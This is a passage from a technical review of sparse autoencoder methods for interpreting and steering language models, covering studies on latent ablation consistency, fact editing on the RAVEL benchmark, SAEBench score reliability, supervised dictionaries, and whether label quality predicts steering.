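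Guo and colleagues measured the step size at which such problems begin. When the step was as large as a latent's highest observed activation, attribution still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly every latent. At five times that size, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents.

They also found that nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the space spanned by differences between the observed activations. But they compared prompts in groups of at most 11, and the differences among 11 activations span at most 10 dimensions. A much larger sample of text might well include variation in the steering direction.

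### One latent in many contexts

Even a well-chosen latent may not have the same effect everywhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this by ablating the same latent in up to 64 contexts where it fires. In each context, they ran the model once with the full reconstruction and once with the latent removed, and recorded the change in the scores of all possible next tokens. They scaled each change to length 1, which gives the directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and averaged the similarity of every pair:

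$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k .$$

If ablating a latent always pushes the output in the same direction, $C$ is 1. If the directions in three contexts are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the three pairs have similarities of 1, 0 and 0, so $C$ is 1/3. $C$ can be low even when the effects follow a simple pattern, such as lying along one line but pointing in opposite directions. Hoang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the effects lie along a single axis, fall into a few clusters, or are confined to a few dimensions.

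They applied the tests to three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. For factual knowledge, they used latents that help to change which country the model places a city in:

| SAE | Latents with enough data | One consistent direction | Confined to a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) |

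Almost no latent had a single consistent effect, and the Matryoshka SAE did no better than TopK. The exact counts depend on the thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose, but a different threshold seems very unlikely to turn 6 latents out of 1,750 into a majority. The selection of latents also probably made the effects look more scattered, because it included 12,900 from the ReLU SAE alone, and many of these are unlikely to have much to do with a city's country.

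The researchers also tested latents that fired reliably during tasks whose answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a word from an earlier sequence or applying a made-up rule. Only three of the 239 such latents across the three SAEs had one consistent direction, but groups of these latents were clearly important. Ablating nine TopK latents reduced accuracy on a labelling task from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine equally active random latents left it at 94%. In the Matryoshka SAE, ablating 20 latents reduced accuracy on the made-up rules to 18%, compared with 92% for random ones.

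These latents may represent the network well. A latent that helps to copy a word must make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so its effect on the output has to change. An accurate label would describe the copying instead of naming a word. Even if such a latent were faithful to the network, it would be a poor choice for steering with a fixed direction.

Researchers might want to know in advance which latents have steady effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 latents in each of four language models. The study measured how consistently each latent changed the output across contexts, and how many latents in a later layer it disturbed relative to the size of its effect on the output.

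Simple statistics gathered before steering predicted both measures better than a latent's firing rate or strength did. The most useful statistic differed between models. In GPT-2 small, it was how crowded the dictionary is around the latent's direction, which gives some support to the penalty on overlapping directions that Miller and colleagues proposed. In Pythia-70M, the tokens that a latent directly promotes best predicted its side effects. When Duan used the predictions to pick new latents, the selected latents were steadier and less disruptive in GPT-2 small, but were better on only one measure in the other models.

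### Changing a city's country but not its continent

A stricter test is whether an edit can change one fact while preserving a closely related one. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used data from the RAVEL benchmark on the countries and continents of 40 cities. To edit the country of Toronto, for example, they copied some of the latents' values on "Tokyo" into the activation for "Toronto". A successful edit would make the model place Toronto in Japan but keep it in North America. They trained a separate mask for each SAE to select which latents to copy.

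They compared four public SAEs with two alternatives. One was to copy individual coordinates of the activation, which they call neurons. The other was distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that rotates the activation to find directions that carry the country but not the continent. DAS uses the correct answers to learn its directions, so it indicates how well any linear method could do. These are the results at layer 5 for edits to the country:

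| Directions | Country changed | Continent kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 98% | 91% | 94% |
| Neurons | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| TopK SAE | 88% | 53% | 70% |
| ReLU SAE | 79% | 48% | 64% |
| End-to-end SAE | 66% | 22% | 44% |
| End-to-end SAE with later layers | 66% | 22% | 44% |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that SAEs struggle to match neurons, but the neuron score overstates how well neurons separate country from continent. The neuron mask copied 88% of all coordinates, which is nearly the same as replacing Toronto with Tokyo. A full replacement changes the country almost every time and leaves the continent right whenever both cities are on the same one, which probably explains most of the 49% score. The TopK SAE's mask copied about two thirds of the active latents and had a similar result. Neither method separated the two facts well, and the gap between both of them and DAS is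 more important than the comparison between neurons and SAEs.

The two end-to-end SAEs, from Braun and colleagues, did worst. Their reconstructions at layer 5 preserved 83 to 84% of the model's answers about countries, so they kept most of the knowledge, but not in latents that could be exchanged. One possible reason is that, as Braun and colleagues noted, the right prediction can come from an activation unlike the original. Latents from two cities may then combine into an activation that later layers can't use. The version also trained to match later layers' activations should be less prone to this, but it scored no higher.

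The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of end-to-end training, because the SAEs came from different groups and differed in other ways. Some layer 1 results are also hard to reconcile. The later-layer version's reconstructions preserved only 1% of the country answers there, but copying its latents supposedly produced the right new country in 86% of cases. Still, the comparison agrees with Karvonen's later finding that training on both reconstruction and output lowers RAVEL scores. So far, RAVEL results provide no evidence that training an SAE on the network's output from the start makes individual facts easier to edit.

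### Which SAEBench scores to trust

SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) applies a newer version of the RAVEL test to seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores in the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents. This is the strongest evidence that a hierarchical design can improve control over a language model's answers. It doesn't extend to HSAE (Luo et al.), which scored slightly below ordinary SAEs at three of four sizes. None of the seven designs was end-to-end or otherwise causal.

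RAVEL is also one of the more dependable scores in the suite. When Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, the RAVEL score varied so little that a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs would exceed the test's own noise. Differences between training runs add further noise, but RAVEL was still one of the few scores that could distinguish closely related Matryoshka SAEs. It is harder to check whether RAVEL measures the right thing, because it needs a real language model, whereas Chanin validated other scores on synthetic data with known features.

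Chanin advises against using two scores, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. When the tests ablated 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would suggest that untrained SAEs are better than trained ones. With 50 latents, the average targeted probe perturbation score was 0.094, but a difference between two SAEs had to be at least 0.083 to be reliable. On synthetic data, worse SAEs had higher spurious correlation removal scores when many latents were removed.

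This weakens much of the evidence about erasing concepts, including the large advantage of Matryoshka SAEs in Bussmann and colleagues' tests. That advantage is probably too large to be random noise, but whether it reflects better latents is less clear. The same problem makes the mixed results for Karvonen's fine-tuning and for ReSAE harder to interpret, since both relied partly on these scores.

### Dictionaries built from labels

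RAVEL requires people to decide in advance which facts the network should store separately. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reduces this problem by using a task whose mechanism researchers had already studied in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work found that the model relies on three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which comes first.

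The researchers built a supervised dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for a name in a given role is the average activation on prompts where the name has that role, minus the average over all prompts. For example, if the overall average is (1, 1), the average for prompts where Mary is the recipient is (3, 1), and the average for prompts where John is the recipient is (0, 1), then Mary's vector is (2, 0) and John's is (−1, 0). Changing the recipient from John to Mary means subtracting John's vector from the activation and adding Mary's, a net change of (3, 0).

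Makelov and colleagues tested an edit by writing the prompt it was meant to imitate, copying that prompt's activation into the model, and checking whether the edit led to the same next word as the copied activation. To make the edit with an SAE, they removed one latent and added another, chosen to bring the activation as close as possible to the copied one.

This test alone would reward feature composition. A dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of the three attributes could make any edit by exchanging one latent for another, without separating anything. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. For latent $i$, this share is

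$$\frac{z_i\, d_i \cdot (\hat{x} - b_{\text{dec}})}{\lVert \hat{x} - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2} .$$

For the French recipe (3, 4), removing the French latent from $3d_A + 4d_B$ takes away $9/25$ (36%) of the reconstruction, while removing the combined "French recipe" latent takes away all of it.

On this test, ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs came close to it, as did gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. An SAE with frozen random directions did far worse, so training had found directions that matter for the task. Allowing more latents per edit helped only slightly.

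However, the conditions were unusually favourable, because the successful SAEs learned only from sentences of this one kind and the TopK SAE had three active latents to represent three attributes. ReLU SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse at editing than those trained on the task, and even their full reconstructions preserved the behaviour poorly. The results show that an unsupervised dictionary can come close to a supervised one when the data contain little besides the task. Makelov and colleagues tested no hierarchical or end-to-end SAEs, but their measure of edit size would be well suited to evaluating hierarchical designs, because it penalises the composite latents those designs are supposed to avoid.

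### Label quality and steering in 90 SAEs

Claims about new SAE designs often rest on a score for how easily a language model can label their latents. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score predicts how well an SAE works for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity.

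The steering test used 100 labelled latents from each SAE to steer the model while it followed ordinary instructions. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction, and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them gives a score of 0. An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 for the others scores $3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$.

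The rankings of SAEs by label quality and by steering agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that in any pair of SAEs, the one with better labels was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among the densest ones. Average steering scores were low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2.

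Part of the reason is that most latents steer the model poorly, as Arad and colleagues had found. Wang and colleagues therefore selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. They measured this as the change in the negative logarithm of the token's probability, which is −0.47 if the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Selecting latents with large changes in either direction raised the average scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. Some of this gain may come from trying several groups of latents and keeping the best group for each SAE.

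Among the selected latents, the correlation with label quality fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Better labels are therefore not evidence that a new design gives better control. However, the study compared whole SAEs, and a user still needs a correct label to know what a particular latent will do. Stronger steering also doesn't imply more interpretable latents, since Gradient SAEs had much stronger steering effects than TopK SAEs but their latents were about equally easy to interpret.

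All five designs were flat and trained mainly on reconstruction, so the study doesn't show whether hierarchical or causal training would strengthen the link between label quality and steering. If causal training works as intended, the two should agree more closely in causally trained SAEs than in the 90 SAEs tested here.

### Neurons as an alternative

The late-2026 findings of Cammarata and of Shone and Dunlap challenge the case for learning a dictionary at all. If most MLP neurons are already readable, intervening on them has several advantages over intervening on latents.

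A neuron is part of the network's own computation. Its activation sets the size of its contribution to the rest of the network, and the network's weights fix the direction. Ablating the neuron removes exactly that contribution, with no reconstruction error. No sparsity penalty favors keeping a neuron inactive when a more specific one fires, so the usual argument for expecting feature absorption doesn't apply. Hierarchical SAEs are designed to fix a problem that comes largely from training a sparse dictionary, a step that using neurons doesn't require.

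The poor result for neurons in Chaudhary and Geiger's test is weak evidence against this view, because their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through weight matrices that can mix its coordinates freely, so there is little reason to expect one coordinate to hold one concept. Each MLP neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes it more likely to act as a separate unit.

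Intervening on neurons still has the general problems of intervention. If several neurons write the same information, ablating one may change nothing. Forcing a neuron to an extreme value can disturb later layers, just as strong steering does. Based on inneratom-ai's counts, large models may also have too many readable neurons to work with.

Neurons also cover only part of what researchers want to edit. Information about a city's country may reach the residual stream through many neurons and attention heads in several layers. If so, changing it in one step requires a direction that combines their contributions, and DAS finds such directions in GPT-2 small. An SAE could still be useful if it found them without labels, but the SAEs in that test did not find them.

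A direct comparison would edit the same facts using MLP neurons, SAE latents and supervised directions, limiting each method to the same small change to the network. Studies of hierarchical and causal SAEs have mostly compared them with other SAEs. That is an easier test if ordinary sparse training causes the failures that the new designs correct.
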